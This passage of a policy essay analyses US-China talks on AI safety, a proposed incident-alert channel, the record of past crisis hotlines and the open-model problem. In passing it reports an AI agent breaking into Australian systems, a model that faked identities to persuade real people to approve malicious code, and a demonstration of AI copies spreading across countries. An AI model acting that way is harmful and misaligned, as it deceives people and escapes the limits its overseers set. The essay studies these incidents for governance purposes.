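Trade bargaining explains when the talks took place and who ran them better than it explains why they covered AI safety. Economic officials ran the talks during a trade truce that both governments wanted to extend. Governments also need something to announce at summits, and they can start a dialogue without making tariff concessions. But looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg, and Washington tightened them before Shenzhen. If Beijing offered to discuss AI safety in return for looser controls, it did not get them. More likely, the truce made talks possible and hacking gave the two governments a subject to discuss.

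According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators instead argue that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The presidents had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier, so the Shanghai partnerships cannot have caused it.

The London statement of April 2026 asked the leading AI countries to share warnings of AI-enabled cyber threats five months before Bessent raised a similar idea with He, so it could have influenced him. However, a warning line is an obvious idea. Governments have used them since the Cold War, and an official worried about AI hacking that spring could easily have thought of one without reading the statement. Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system three days after Bessent's proposal, so that request cannot have been the source.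 But Amodei could have suggested the idea to Bessent in private, since they had met in April.

Two publications from Tsinghua show how experts hoped to influence the talks. When the governments announced that the dialogue would resume, the Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, drew on its earlier track 2 sessions and three reports on AI terminology for the essay collection in which Qi and Sun discussed nuclear launches. In the other publication, the center argues that track 2 can build a consensus among experts that "can eventually support official talks". However, neither Bessent nor He is known to have credited a track 2 paper.

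The two governments could not agree on a name for the subject, despite years of work on shared definitions. That is a little awkward for the terminology project, though no glossary could have stopped Trump from coining his own term. If experts influenced the agenda, they most likely did so on the exchange of testing methods, which Bucknall and colleagues had recommended in 2025. But American officials could have taken that idea from their own testing centre.

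### How an alert would travel

A useful warning has to get through five steps:

1. A company notices that one of its systems has done something dangerous.
2. The company tells its government.
3. Officials decide that the event is serious enough to report.
4. They send a message to an agreed office in the other country.
5. Somebody there believes the message and passes it to people who can act, such as the operators of a power grid.

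If each step independently worked 80 percent of the time, only about one incident in three would lead to a useful warning. The telephone line is the easy part. In the United States, the second step depends largely on California's reporting law and on promises by individual companies, such as the one Anthropic made in June to get its export controls lifted.

The third step needs a definition, which the governments have not published. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kinds of incident would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Two cases from 2026 show the difficulty. One is the Australian break-in by an OpenAI agent. In the other, which emerged in August, an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to try to get them to approve malicious code. Neither was an attack on China, so a narrow definition would exclude both, but a broad one might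 produce so many messages that recipients stopped paying attention.

A government also has reasons not to report an incident. Reporting embarrasses the company involved and shows a rival what the company's best models can do. Officials would be most willing to report when silence seemed more dangerous, for example if an American company's agent was attacking Chinese hospitals and Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A warning would also be most useful then, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. To be believed, the sender might have to hand over evidence, such as logs of what the agent did, which would reveal still more about the model.

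### Why earlier lines went unanswered

Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the Middle East war of 1967. The United States and China set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. Their record of talking in a crisis is much worse:

- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's calls for about a week.
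- In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials.
- In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The equipment worked in all of these cases, but Chinese officials are usually reluctant to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position, and the person who answers the phone rarely has the authority to depart from it. Refusing a call is also an easy way to show anger. Some Chinese strategists also object that crisis lines encourage the United States to operate ships and aircraft near China by making it safer to do so.

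Some of these difficulties don't apply to AI incidents. A company's runaway agent isn't an insult from a foreign government, and a hotline for reporting one does not make it safer to send spy planes. But delay could do more harm. In Palisade Research's demonstration, AI copies reached three countries within hours. Chinese leaders might well take half a day to agree on a reply, and the agent could have spread far by then.

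Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The nuclear risk reduction centres that the United States and the Soviet Union ran from 1988 are a better model for this than the Cold War hotline. The centres sent each other routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests, so their staff knew the procedure and had practice in using it. An AI channel could carry a monthly test message and notice of minor incidents, so that staff would have experience with it before the first serious alert.

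### Who would answer

Asia Society found that authority over AI in Beijing was divided, and this limited what the Geneva talks could achieve. China's diplomats could listen and report back, but they could not commit the agencies that regulate AI. Putting He Lifeng and Bessent in charge solved much of this problem, because He is senior enough to get an answer from several ministries and Bessent had already shown that he could get Trump to approve an AI policy.

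The US Treasury and a vice premier's office are less help with expertise. Neither tests AI models, so each would depend on others to judge whether an alert was serious. Washington could ask its testing centre or the National Security Agency. Beijing could ask the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, though these two Chinese bodies may lack the power to demand answers from a company. The Chinese scientists from the dialogues might help most here, because they can understand a technical alert, know some of their American counterparts, and already advise ministries. Their influence would be less visible than a red line, and it would depend on Beijing giving them a formal role.

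Leaving economic officials in charge also ties the channel to trade, because a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt an AI dialogue run by the people negotiating them. China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, it cancelled several military talks and suspended others on climate change and drugs after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. A small permanent office on each side, with standing permission to send and receive alerts, would be less exposed to such disputes.

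Brookings lists several questions that the two governments still have to settle, including who takes part, chip controls, China's access to American models, the involvement of other countries, and open models. Open models may be the hardest to fit into an incident channel. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the developer may never learn of it. Beijing would then have nothing to report, and Washington would probably hear about the attack from the hospital.
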